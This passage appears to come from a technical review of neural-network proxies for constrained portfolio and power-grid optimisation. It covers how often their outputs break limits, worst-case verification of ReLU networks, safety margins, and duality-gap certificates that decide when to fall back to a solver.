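Jumps may explain part of this. In the earlier example with two uncorrelated assets, volatilities of 20% and a limit of 15%, the best weights jump from 0.323 and 0.677 to 0.677 and 0.323. A network that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 near the jump has a total error of 0.354, but its portfolio has a volatility of 14.1%. Blending two portfolios at the limit diversifies them and brings the volatility below the limit. A blend also meets any class cap that both portfolios meet.

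A rate of exactly zero is still hard to believe, because other kinds of error should occasionally produce a large deviation and a breach together. The count may have used a looser tolerance than the table. Even if the zero is correct, it means that all the breaches occurred in problems where the weights were nearly correct. It therefore doesn't show that NeuralEF respects the volatility limit, and a small weight error is no evidence that an answer is feasible.

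### Half precision, wider inputs and the reallocation step

Half precision lowered the share of two-asset answers that met the volatility limit from 98.4% to 87.6%, but raised the share for twelve assets from 70.8% to 79.5%. The paper describes the effect on both limits as a degradation, although the weighted share of answers that met the volatility limit rose by almost six percentage points.

The weights hardly changed. For two assets, the 95% quantile of the error rose from 0.0122 to 0.0125. At least one answer in ten therefore went from passing to failing because of changes so small that they barely affected that quantile. The improvement for larger portfolios probably reflects the direction in which rounding moved the answers rather than better solutions.

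Rounding can also undo a limit that a layer has enforced. The half-precision number closest to 0.74 is about 0.74023. If a layer clips an asset to a maximum of 0.74 and stores the result in this format, the asset ends up about $234,000 over its maximum in a $1 billion portfolio. This could be why two-asset portfolios lost their perfect score on class caps.

Another test used inputs outside the training range. Volatility targets ran from 1% to 30% instead of 5% to 15%, expected returns went up to 400%, and the minimum total went down to 0.2 instead of 0.6. The largest errors were much larger than before, especially for portfolios with many assets, and Chatigny and colleagues advise against using the network outside its training range. The paper plots errors in weights and returns for this test but gives no breach rates.

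They suggest rescaling returns that are too high. Dividing every expected return by the same positive number is safe because it does not change which portfolio is best. But their example subtracts 3 from each return, turning 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 into 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Subtraction is safe in general only when the portfolio's total is fixed, because otherwise it makes investing less look more attractive.

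Two networks were trained for five days each, one with the reallocation step and one without. The network with the step had smaller weight errors and smaller violations of the class caps and the volatility limit, though the step enforces neither of those limits. With only one training run of each kind, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

Chatigny and colleagues caution users to take these breaches into account before using NeuralEF where safety is critical. They consider it suitable for simulations that only need averages.

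### Later tests on portfolios

Later portfolio studies measure different things, so they are hard to compare directly. *Towards graph neural networks for provably solving convex optimization problems* (2025) tested networks on about 100 synthetic Markowitz problems. The better of two networks that predicted the portfolio directly had an average objective gap of 0.3% and an average violation of 0.002, relative to the scale of each limit. Networks that kept every step feasible had larger gaps, of about 1%, but violations below one millionth. Violations are averaged over all the limits in a problem, so the average can be small even when one limit is badly broken, if many others hold.

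*T-SKM-Net* also reports averages for its portfolio test, which required at least half the money to be in chosen technology shares. A network without a correction fell short by 0.496 on average, so it held almost none of those shares. DC3 fell short by 0.084 on average. An investor would want to know whether every portfolio was 0.084 short or about one in six held none of the required shares and the rest complied, but both cases give the same average.

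*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, November 2026) reports how often limits were broken by a network trained to trade ten exchange-traded funds. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, so it learned from the returns it earned rather than from a solver's answers. The rules limit concentration and the shares of equities, bonds and commodities, and they change when a statistical model detects a bull market, a bear market or a crisis. The table covers January 2021 to May 2026 and averages the learned strategies over five training runs.

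| Strategy | Days with a breach | Crisis days with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for return only | 96–98% | 98–100% |
| Penalty subtracted from the return | 33.4% | 56.5% |
| Separate safety term in training | 4.8% | 25.2% |
| Equal weights, never changed | 7.2% | 100% |
| Equal weights projected onto the current limits | 0% | 0% |

The safety term cut breaches far more than the penalty did, but the median remaining breach was still 4.6 percentage points, or $46 million in a $1 billion portfolio. Breaches were also concentrated in particular periods. A network with a slightly weaker safety term broke a rule on 22.3% of days during the first three days of a bull market, and on 7.5% of days after that. An overall rate does not show such differences between periods. Equal weights had almost as low a rate as the best network only because there were just 97 crisis days.

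### Later tests on power grids

Power-grid tests confirm that a near-optimal objective value is little evidence of feasibility. Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested a pretrained network from Microsoft on 500 cases for each of two synthetic grids. On the Texas grid, the version with the lowest median cost gap, 0.44%, overloaded at least one power line in 24.1% of cases. A version trained on ten times as many local examples had a larger gap, 1.36%, but overloaded lines in fewer cases, 17.9%. On the South Carolina grid, every version overloaded a line in every case. A line counted as overloaded only if it exceeded its limit by more than 0.1%, so rounding errors do not explain these rates.

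*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a dozen methods on 1,000 test cases per grid. On a simplified model of a 300-node grid, plain linear regression came within 0.003% of the solver's average cost but broke network limits. More training data generally made the neural networks more accurate but did not consistently reduce some kinds of violation.

Another test used a heavily loaded version of a 118-node grid, with demand and limits that differed from those in training. One ordinary network's average error in generator output rose from 0.3% to 87%. Only two methods kept violations low, and both followed the network with an optimisation that used the new limits. Networks whose training penalised violations did no better than an ordinary network, because the penalties had trained them to meet the old limits.

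### Errors that remain in an average

Chatigny and colleagues argue that NeuralEF's errors do not affect the results of a simulation if the number of samples is large enough. This is true only of errors that cancel out. Let s be the standard deviation of the simulated quantity, N the number of samples and b the proxy's bias, meaning its average error over the simulated problems. The typical error of the simulated average is

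√(s²/N + b²).

More samples shrink the first term but not the second. Suppose portfolio returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across scenarios, and the proxy's returns are 0.05 points too low on average.

| Samples | Random error | Total error with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 points | 0.112 points |
| 1 million | 0.010 points | 0.051 points |
| 100 million | 0.001 points | 0.050 points |

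Beyond 40,000 samples, the bias is larger than the random error. The bias is more likely to matter with a fast proxy, because users can draw so many samples that the random error almost vanishes.

The simulated average return is likely to be biased. If an enforcement layer makes every answer feasible, no answer can have a higher return than the solver's, so the errors in return cannot cancel and the simulated average is too low by the average shortfall. Without such a layer, some answers have too high a return because they break limits, and this excess may offset or outweigh the shortfall.

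Weight errors also bias volatility upward. Even if the errors e average zero for a given problem, the average variance is x*′Qx* plus the average of e′Qe, which is never negative. This bias is small when the errors are small, but larger samples do not remove it.

Some simulated quantities are much more sensitive to the network's errors. An analyst who uses the solver to estimate how often the portfolio exceeds its effective volatility limit would get zero, apart from rounding. With NeuralEF, the estimate would be about 26% on problems like those in the test set, and taking more samples would make it more precise without correcting the error.

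The analyst can measure the bias and remove most of it by also running the solver on a random subset of m problems. The corrected average is the proxy's average over all N samples plus the average of solver minus proxy on the subset. If the subset is a separate sample and the differences have a standard deviation of d, the typical error is √(s²/N + d²/m). In the example, if d is 0.5 points, 10,000 solver runs (1% as many as without the proxy) reduce the total error at one million samples from 0.051 to 0.011 points.

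### What a test should report

Neither a breach rate, even with a stated tolerance, nor an average violation is enough on its own to judge a proxy. Suppose one proxy exceeds a class cap by 0.0001 in half of all tests, and another exceeds it by 0.05 in one test in a thousand. Both have an average violation of 0.00005. With a tolerance of 0.001, the first proxy never fails, while the second occasionally puts a $1 billion portfolio $50 million over its cap.

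A useful test reports how often each kind of limit is broken and how large the typical and worst violations are. Min and Azizan give the maximum and average violation and the number of broken limits. *DiffOPF* (2025) adds the average over the worst 10% of cases. In its test on one grid, that average was 0.310 for voltage violations, compared with 0.132 over all cases. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) gives the median, the 95% quantile and the maximum for each type of limit. For one network's limits on reactive power, the maximum violation was about 13 times the median.

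The results should also be split by the number of active limits, which is one of the two features that make a problem hard. The developer can count the active limits from the solver's answer. On the simplified grids that Liu and colleagues tested, the training data contained 3 combinations of active limits with 30 nodes and 1,032 with 300, and an ordinary network's violations rose from almost zero to about 1 on their combined measure.

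The other is the distance from a jump, which a developer can estimate by changing each expected return by a small amount, such as 0.1 percentage points, and solving the problem again. If the solver's weights move a lot, the problem is close to a jump. For the volatility limit, the test should also separate attainable targets from unattainable ones.

Developers should run the same check on the solver's own answers. In the test by Kemabonta and colleagues, one conventional solver's answers overloaded lines in 98.8% of the South Carolina cases, while two others' overloaded none. Without this comparison, a developer could blame the network for faults in its training examples or in the check.

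The report should also say how many cases the developer left out. Liu and colleagues could calculate violations only when a later power-flow calculation succeeded. For one method on the 300-node grid, it succeeded in 3.3% of cases.

### What a test without breaches establishes

If the true breach rate is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

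p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the breach rate is therefore below about 3/n.

| Tests without a breach | Breach rate is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |

Constante Flores and colleagues found no breach on 100 random inputs, but that result alone would not rule out a breach rate of almost 3%. Their guarantee comes from the proof behind the method. Each kind of problem also needs enough tests of its own, because a million tests provide little evidence about a rare kind if only 100 of them are of that kind.

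The tests must be independent, as draws from a random generator are. Consecutive market days don't meet this condition. The 97 crisis days in the study by Yıldız and colleagues come from a few episodes in which each day resembles the one before, so they count as far fewer than 97 independent tests.

The bound also applies only to the system and the distribution of inputs that the developer tested. NeuralEF's tests included about 25,000 two-asset problems, and none of the single-precision answers broke a class cap, which puts the rate of breaches below about 0.012%. In half precision, 2.4% of the answers to two-asset problems broke a cap, 200 times the bound. Different inputs can have an even larger effect, as the heavily loaded grid showed. Ruling out a breach anywhere in a continuous range of inputs requires a proof that covers the whole range, because no number of random tests can check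 every input.

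## Bounding the worst violation over all inputs

After training, a network's parameters are fixed, so its output depends only on the problem data it takes as input. Its worst-case violation is the largest amount by which the output exceeds a limit over all inputs in a stated range. Finding this value is an optimisation problem, with the network's input as the decision variable and the violation as the objective to maximise. Solving the problem exactly proves a bound on the violation for every input in the range.

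### Writing a network as linear inequalities

The method suits networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes g, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs h = max(0, g). The unit is on when g is positive and off when g is negative. Suppose g always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. With a variable s that can only be 0 or 1, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

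h ≥ 0, h ≥ g, h ≤ Us, h ≤ g − L(1 − s).

If s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give h = g, and the first then requires g to be at least zero. If s = 0, the first and third give h = 0, and the second requires g to be at most zero.

The rest of the network is linear. A developer adds linear inequalities for the range of inputs and maximises a′x̂ − b, the amount by which the output x̂ violates the limit a′x ≤ b. This is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that some variables must be whole numbers. Solving one for each limit gives the worst-case violation.

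### A network with two units

Suppose a fully invested portfolio has two assets and asset 1 is capped at 0.6. The only input is d, the expected return of asset 1 minus that of asset 2, which ranges from −1 to 1 percentage points. The trained network has two units, h₁ = max(0, d + 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, d − 0.2), and its weight for asset 1 is

x̂₁ = 0.2 + 0.6h₁ − 0.7h₂.

Tests at d = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 give weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.59 and 0.54, all within the cap, but checking the combinations of units gives a different answer.

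| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Range of d | Weight of asset 1 | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| On | Off | −0.5 to 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.6d | 0.62 |
| On | On | 0.2 to 1 | 0.64 − 0.1d | 0.62 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

The worst-case violation is 0.02, at d = 0.2.

A solver uses branch and bound to avoid listing every combination. It first lets each s take any value between 0 and 1. The last two inequalities then combine into h ≤ U(g − L)/(U − L), which bounds the ReLU from above by a straight line. For unit 1, g runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so h₁ ≤ 0.75(d + 1). With this upper limit for h₁ and the smallest allowed h₂, the largest possible weight is 0.74, again at d = 0.2, so the violation cannot exceed 0.14.

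The solver then splits the problem into two cases. The weight is at most 0.2 when unit 1 is off and at most 0.62 when it is on. The network outputs 0.62 at d = 0.2, so 0.62 is the maximum and the search ends.

If the solver had stopped before the split, its bound of 0.14 would still have been valid, because allowing fractional values of s only adds possibilities. Running the network at d = 0.2 shows a violation of 0.02, so the worst violation would lie between 0.02 and 0.14. Later splits narrow this interval, and a developer can stop as soon as the upper end is acceptable.

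Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, warn that values of L and U too close to zero make the formulation invalid, while values too far from zero weaken the bounds and cause numerical problems. If the developer sets U to 0.6 for unit 1, the inequalities rule out every d above 0.1. The solver then reports a largest weight of 0.56, which is an invalid proof that the network respects the cap. With U = 15 the formulation is valid, but the first bound on the violation loosens from 0.14 to 0.30.

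### Why large networks are hard to search

A network with N units has up to 2ᴺ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁴⁵ for 150 units. Many are impossible, like the one in the last row of the table. Fang and Serra note that five units in a single layer can produce at most 16 of their 32 combinations when the network has two inputs. More inputs make more combinations possible, and a twelve-asset portfolio has at least 90 inputs.

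Fang and Serra trained 1,900 networks to predict revenue from advertising and used a solver to optimise over them. Solving time rose steadily with network size, but the decisions hardly improved beyond a certain size. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, makes the optimisation easier and need not reduce accuracy. Among networks with at least 500 units per layer, the best trade-offs between size and accuracy came from removing 80% or 90% of the weights.

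This kind of search can't handle NeuralEF as it stands, because a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies variables together and uses exponentials. If a ReLU network replaced the transformer, the search could handle class caps, since the excess over a cap is linear in the portfolio weights and the cap. The volatility limit would still be difficult, because x′Qx multiplies the portfolio weights by each other and by the covariances, which are also inputs.

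### Worst cases in power-grid dispatch

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply this search to learned proxies in power systems. They used a linear model of the grid and let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Their neural networks had three layers of 50 units, with 80% of the weights set to zero. The table shows the largest violation of generator limits in megawatts, averaged over five trained networks per grid.

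| Nodes | Average test case | Worst of 100,000 samples | Worst found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.7 | 52 | 271 |
| 57 | 0.2 | 4 | 24 |
| 118 | 8.2 | 149 | 998 |
| 162 | 9.1 | 228 | 1,563 |
| 300 | 15.3 | 475 | 3,659 |

On the 118-node grid, the worst violation was about 120 times the average and equalled 23.5% of the grid's maximum total demand. The largest violation found in 100,000 samples was less than half as large. On the 57-node grid, the search found that no demand in the range could overload a power line.

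The worst predictions were also far from the optimum. On the 118-node grid, one generator's output was wrong by 266% of its operating range, compared with 3.4% for the least accurate generator in an average test case. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, used smaller networks and found a worst error of 542% on that grid, where the average was 8.4%, and 788% on the 162-node grid, where the average was 23.7%.

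An error above 100% means the prediction is outside the generator's limits, so clipping would reduce the error to at most 100%. But in 18 of the 35 networks that Venzke and colleagues tested, the worst violation occurred at the generator that makes up the difference between predicted supply and demand. Clipping that generator alone would leave the grid unbalanced. A proportional repair would both bring the generator within its limits and balance the grid.

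The worst inputs lay at the edges of the range. For three of the grids, shrinking each load's range by eight percentage points at both ends reduced every worst-case figure to below 20% of its original value. Developers can therefore improve the guarantee by training on a wider range than they intend to use.

However, these proofs have a gap. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit that was always on or always off in their samples, which was more than half of all units. An unsampled input could still switch such a unit, so the true worst case may be larger. Fixing a unit is safe only when bounds on g prove that it cannot switch.

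Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis reduced the worst cases by adding the optimality conditions, which hold at the exact solution, to the training loss. The worst generator violation fell by 60–64% on the three grids they tested. Training took almost three times as long, and the average error on the 118-node grid rose from 0.68% to 1.24%. Their table shows the worst optimality gap rising from 58% to 69% on the largest grid, although they write that it improved on all three.

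### Training against the worst case

The exact search took several minutes per network, which is far too long to repeat at every training step. Bound propagation is a faster method that replaces each unit with one straight line above it and one below. In the two-asset example, h₁ is at most 0.75(d + 1), and h₂ is at least α(d − 0.2) for any α between 0 and 1. The weight of asset 1 is therefore at most

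0.65 + 0.45d − 0.7α(d − 0.2).

With α = 0, this is at most 1.10 over the range of d, and with α = 1 it is at most 1.04. At α = 0.643 the terms in d cancel and the bound is 0.74, the same as the solver's first bound. The basic method, CROWN, sets α by a fixed rule. A slower version, α-CROWN, searches for the best α, and β-CROWN also splits units into on and off cases, as branch and bound does.

These bounds need only ordinary arithmetic, so a developer can calculate how each network parameter affects them and train the network to reduce them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls this certified training and notes that it can make networks much easier to verify.

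*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, October 2025) applies the idea to the full physical equations of a grid, which are neither linear nor convex. Its main networks predict the voltage at every node, and formulas then give the line currents and generator outputs. Linear bounds also replace the products in these formulas. After training, the slower methods compute the final bounds. The table shows the proven upper bound on each violation, first for ordinary training and then for training against worst cases, in units where the nominal voltage is 1.

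| Nodes | Units in each of three layers | Voltage | Line current | Generator power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0 | 68.9 → 0.73 |
| 118 | 100 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 71.0 → 2.32 |
| 300 | 150 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 171.9 → 17.2 |
| 793 | 250 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.3 → 2.12 | 3,820 → 4.66 |

Only the line limits on the 57-node grid were proven never to be violated. A remaining voltage violation of 0.35 is 35% of the nominal voltage, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may need to be smaller before operators can use the neural network widely. Generator violations matter less because operators can clip the generator outputs.

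The networks probably improved less than the table suggests. Time limits of 100 or 300 seconds cut the searches short, so the figures for ordinary training partly reflect very loose bounds. In 5,000 test cases on the 793-node grid, the largest voltage violation was 0.01 with ordinary training and 0.05 with training against worst cases. Training against worst cases clearly made much stronger proofs possible, but nobody knows how much it reduced the true worst case. It also took 42% longer on that grid, and the average match to active demand at individual nodes fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

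### The worst optimality gap of a feasible proxy

Even if an enforcement layer makes every output feasible, the outputs can still be suboptimal. On a minimisation problem, the worst optimality gap is the largest value, over all inputs z, of f(x̂(z); z) minus the solver's best objective value. Finding it seems to require solving one optimisation problem inside another. Earlier work handled the inner problem by adding its optimality conditions, which require many extra binary variables and generally work only for convex problems.

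Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, show that these conditions are unnecessary. Their program chooses both the input z and a competing decision x:

maximise f(x̂(z); z) − f(x; z) over all z in the range and all x in C(z).

For any given z, the difference is largest when f(x; z) is smallest, so the maximisation selects an optimal x by itself. The argument holds without convexity, but the program must include the enforcement layer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues wrote theirs as mixed-integer constraints.

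On a 300-node grid whose overall demand varied by up to 2%, the shorter program took 7 minutes and the longer one took 22. When demand varied by up to 5%, the shorter program took almost three hours. Neither program finished within six hours at 10% or 20%, or for any range on a 1,354-node grid. For the largest range on that grid, the worst gap was bounded between $0.58 million and $236 million, which is valid but too wide to be useful.

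They also tested a non-convex problem, in which a proxy chooses items to fit a limited capacity. With 50 items and 10% variation in the data, the solver found the exact worst gap in 11 minutes. With 80 items and 20% variation, it was still far from an answer after six hours.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* cites evidence that proxies with average gaps below 1% can have worst gaps orders of magnitude larger. It proposes certifying each decision separately instead.

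### Turning an error bound into a feasibility guarantee

Training on stricter limits guarantees feasibility only with a proven bound on the network's violations. *DeepOPF+* (2020) proposed such training for power grids as "preventive learning". Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, combined it with an exhaustive search. Suppose the real limit is a′x ≤ b, and the training examples satisfy a′x ≤ b − t. If the search proves that the network never exceeds the stricter limit by more than ρ, then

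a′x̂ ≤ b − t + ρ,

so every output meets the real limit when t is at least ρ. In the two-asset example, training on a cap of 0.58 might lower every weight of asset 1 by 0.02. The largest weight would then be exactly 0.6.

A bound on the approximation error also gives a margin. If the output is always within ε of the solution to the stricter problem, a cap on a class of k assets needs a margin of √k × ε. With two assets and ε = 0.005, that is 0.0071.

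Changing the margin means retraining the network, which changes its errors, so the developer has to repeat the search. Zhao, Pan and colleagues search for the worst input and check whether its violation is within the margin. If not, they solve the stricter problem at and around that input, add the solutions to the training data and train further. With a margin of 7%, this took at most 52 rounds. On grids with 30, 118 and 300 nodes, every test output was feasible, and costs averaged less than 0.19% above the optimum.

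### The price of the margin, and when there is no room for one

The loss in objective value depends on the active limits. In linear programming, a limit's shadow price is the change in the best objective value per unit change in the limit. For small margins tᵢ on limits with shadow prices λᵢ, the loss is the sum of λᵢ × tᵢ.

In the four-asset instance, a margin of 0.01 on the class A cap reduces the return by 0.02 percentage points, so the cap's shadow price is 2 points. Reducing the maximum total takes weight out of asset 3, which returns 6%, so the shadow price of the maximum total is 6 points. A margin of 0.01 on both limits reduces the return by 0.01 × (2 + 6) = 0.08 percentage points, or $800,000 a year on a $1 billion portfolio. The network's errors can reduce the return further. With larger margins, other limits may become active, and the loss is then at least as large as the formula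 gives.

Zhao, Pan and colleagues tighten all the limits by the same percentage, except for bounds on single variables, which the network enforces by clipping. In the four-asset instance, tightening by a fraction η requires the total to lie between 0.81(1 + η) and 1 − η. These bounds meet at η = 0.19/1.81, or 10.5%, and any larger η leaves no feasible portfolio. Tightening by the full 10.5% would lower the return by 0.79 percentage points.

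The margin must leave a feasible decision for every input, so a single difficult input can limit its size. If the cap on class B could fall to 0.10, the two class caps would add up to 0.84, barely above the minimum total of 0.81. The largest possible margin would then be 1.8%.

Equality constraints leave no room for a margin, so Zhao, Pan and colleagues remove them as DC3 does, by calculating some variables from the others. The method still gives no guarantee if the remaining limits have no slack, as with the two overlapping caps of 0.5 in a fully invested portfolio.

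The searches for the largest margin and the worst violation can both stop early, provided the first gives a lower bound on the available margin and the second gives an upper bound on the violation. For linear limits, an unfinished search gives the right bound in both cases. For curved limits, such as a volatility limit, a solver may return only a locally worst input, which underestimates the violation.

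### Assumptions behind the proofs

A proof of this kind covers only the inputs in its stated range. Inputs just outside that range can produce larger violations, since the worst inputs in the power-grid tests lay at its edges.

The proof also assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact, and solvers accept small violations, often around one millionth. A network that runs in half precision is a slightly different function from the one the developer verified. The margin has to cover this difference too, or a network with a proven violation of zero may still violate the constraints slightly.

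If somebody enters a class cap of 0.47 as 0.74, the proof is correct for 0.74 but doesn't establish that the network stays within 0.47. Retraining also invalidates the proof, because it changes the function.

### Compared with an enforcement layer

An exact enforcement layer needs no search, and it still works after retraining and on inputs outside the training range, as long as a feasible decision exists. Proportional repair is such a layer for asset bounds, a budget limit and caps on non-overlapping classes, so there is little reason to prove anything about the raw output instead.

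A proof is computed in advance, so it adds no time to each decision. This makes it more attractive when a layer that enforces the constraints would be slow, as with the full equations of a power grid, but the available bounds are also loosest in these cases.

The two approaches can be combined, with a layer guaranteeing feasibility and a search bounding the optimality gap. This is harder for a portfolio than for the grids that Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested, where generation costs were fixed. A portfolio's expected returns are inputs to the network, so the objective multiplies the network's inputs by its outputs and is no longer linear. A developer could fix the returns and vary only the limits. Alternatively, replacing the products with linear bounds, as Giraud and colleagues did, would give a valid but looser bound on the gap.

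## Checking outputs and falling back to a solver in use

Checking the proxy's answer to each problem during use is much easier than running a worst-case search beforehand, which has to cover every input. The check also remains valid after the developer retrains the network. If an answer fails, the system can repair it or fall back to the ordinary solver.

### The steps for each decision

1. Check that the data are complete and consistent, that every number lies in the range the developer tested, and that the linear limits leave at least one feasible portfolio.
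2. Run the network and any enforcement layer.
3. Round the weights exactly as the order or report will, then compute every limit on those final numbers, using the original data.
4. Accept the answer if every limit holds and, where the user needs it, the optimality gap is small enough.
5. Otherwise repair the answer and return to step 3, or send the problem to the solver.
6. Record the data, the version of the network, the raw and final weights, the largest violation of each kind, and whether the system accepted, repaired or replaced the answer.

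The first step must check more than whether each number is within its range. Correlations must lie between −1 and 1, for example, but three assets cannot all have pairwise correlations of −0.9. If each had a variance of 1, the variance of their sum would be negative (3 − 6 × 0.9 = −2.4). For inputs outside NeuralEF's training range, such as returns or volatilities above 200%, Chatigny and colleagues suggest going back to the solver.

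Step 3 catches a breach whatever the input was. It should also cover the solver's answers, which can break limits too.

Checking limits takes very little computation. For twelve assets, the volatility takes about 300 additions and multiplications and the linear limits a few dozen more. NeuralEF, by comparison, has 7.9 million parameters. Checking optimality is harder because it isn't possible to tell from a portfolio's return how much more another portfolio could earn. In the four-asset instance, the weights 0.55, 0.15, 0.26 and 0 pass all twelve limits and earn 8.26%. This is 0.40 percentage points below the best attainable return, but the system can't detect the shortfall without that return or at least an upper bound on it.

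### Bounding the gap with prices

Linear programming provides such a bound. Take the problem of minimising c′x subject to Ax ≥ b. Its dual problem assigns a price to each limit and collects the prices in a list y:

maximise b′y subject to A′y = c and y ≥ 0.

For any feasible decision x and any prices y that meet the dual's conditions,

c′x = (A′y)′x = y′(Ax) ≥ y′b.

The first step uses A′y = c, and the last uses Ax ≥ b and the nonnegativity of the prices. The bound holds for every feasible x, including the optimal one, so the optimal cost is at least b′y. The proxy's answer x̂ therefore costs at most c′x̂ − b′y more than the optimum. This difference, called the duality gap, can be computed without a solver. It is zero when the prices and the decision are both optimal.

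For a portfolio that maximises return, the prices give an upper bound instead. Each unit of weight in an asset uses one unit each of the total, the asset's class cap and the asset's own maximum. The prices are valid if, for every asset, the prices of these three limits add up to at least the asset's expected return. The bound is the sum of every limit multiplied by its price.

In the four-asset instance, the best prices are the shadow prices, which are 6 percentage points for the total, 2 for the cap on class A and 2 for the maximum on asset 1. They give a bound of 6 × 1 + 2 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.591 = 8.66%, which equals the best return.

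Now suppose a second network predicts 5.9 for the total, 2.2 for class A and zero for class B. Asset 1 returns 10%, so its maximum needs a price of 10 − 5.9 − 2.2 = 1.9. Asset 3 returns 6% and needs 0.1. The other two assets need nothing more. The bound becomes

5.9 × 1 + 2.2 × 0.74 + 1.9 × 0.591 + 0.1 × 0.412 = 8.69%.

The portfolio that earns 8.26% is therefore at most 0.43 points below the best. Dividing 0.43 by the upper bound on the best return gives a certified gap of 5.0%, while the true gap is 4.6%.

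Every asset has a maximum, so the system can complete any nonnegative prices for the total and the classes in this way. The bound therefore holds even if the second network is poorly trained, though it will be looser.

### The accept-or-solve rule

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Michael Klamkin, Mathieu Tanneau and Pascal Van Hentenryck, October 2025) uses this bound to choose between the proxy and a solver for each problem. The user sets a threshold, such as 1%. If the certified gap is at or below it, the system returns the proxy's answer. Otherwise it returns the solver's. No returned answer can then have a gap above the threshold, and the user can change the threshold without retraining.

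One network predicts a generation schedule, which the proportional repair then balances. The limits on power lines are soft, so the repaired schedule is always feasible. The other network predicts a price for the supply–demand balance and one for each line, and formulas give the best values for the remaining prices. Training minimises the duality gap directly, so it needs no solved examples. The gap also shows how much room for improvement remains, which the cost of the schedules alone would not.

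The test used 240,000 problems per grid, enough for 10,000 versions of one day in hourly steps. The baseline was a simplex solver with its work divided perfectly across 24 processors. The table shows the combined system's speedup over this solver, including the fallback, averaged over several training runs.

| Nodes | What training minimised | Gap at most 0.5% | Gap at most 1% | Gap at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
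| 1,354 | The whole gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 | Only the part above 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | The whole gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 | Only the part above 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | The whole gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 | Only the part above 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

Training only on the part of the gap above 1% stops improving an answer once its gap falls below 1%. This helps when the threshold for accepting an answer is 1%, but can work very badly when the threshold is lower. On the smallest grid, the speed-up of 1.9 implies that about half the problems went back to the solver. On the largest grid, the solver took 711 seconds for the whole batch and the networks took 0.64 seconds. A speed-up of 925 leaves about 0.13 seconds for fallback, enough to solve a few dozen of the 240,000 problems if each took the average time.

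Another way to keep the solver's guarantee is to run the solver on every problem, starting from the proxy's answer. Because the solver still runs every time, the speed-ups are limited, and Klamkin and colleagues cite only 2 to 25 times for this approach.

A certificate can fail even when the answer is good, because the prices are inaccurate. With the imperfect prices in the portfolio example, even the solver's optimum has a certified gap of 0.35%, so a system with a threshold of 0.3% would send an optimal answer to the solver. Certificates are also meaningful only for feasible answers. An earlier raw output for the same instance broke the cap on class A and earned 8.68%, more than the best feasible return, so its gap under the best prices would be negative.

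### What changes with a volatility limit

Klamkin and colleagues note that the method extends to curved convex limits through conic duality, though they tested only linear programs. Extending it to a volatility limit V requires one extra dual variable and a reference portfolio w, which can be any portfolio with positive volatility.

Every portfolio x within the limit satisfies (Qw)′x/σ(w) ≤ V, the linear limit that Convex-SKM-Net uses. Like any other linear limit, it can have a nonnegative multiplier τ. The system subtracts τ(Qw)ᵢ/σ(w) from the expected return of each asset i, uses the other linear limits to bound the remaining return, and adds τV to that bound.

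The two uncorrelated assets have volatilities of 20% and 10% and expected returns of 8% and 4%. With full investment, no short positions and a volatility limit of 12%, the best portfolio earns 6.23%. If the second network predicts w = (0.6, 0.4) and τ = 0.25, the deductions are 4.74 and 0.79 percentage points, which leave returns of 3.26% and 3.21%. After these deductions, a fully invested portfolio with no short positions can earn at most 3.26%, so the bound is 3.26% + 0.25 × 12% = 6.26%. If the proxy outputs (0.55, 0.45), which has a volatility of 11.9% and earns 6.20%, the certified gap is 0.9%, compared with a true gap of 0.5%.

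Klamkin and colleagues assume that every problem has a feasible solution. When a soft volatility target cannot be met, the same linear formula can instead certify the least volatile portfolio. Every portfolio x has a volatility of at least (Qw)′x/σ(w), so the smallest value of that expression among portfolios that satisfy the linear limits is a lower bound on V_min.

For example, suppose the target is 8% and the proxy proposes (0.21, 0.79), which has a volatility of 8.95%. Using the proposal itself as w, the two coefficients are 9.39% and 8.83%. Every fully invested portfolio therefore has a volatility of at least 8.83%, so the target is unattainable and the proposal is within 0.12 points of the lowest possible volatility. With class caps, finding the smallest value requires solving a small linear program or bounding it with dual prices again.

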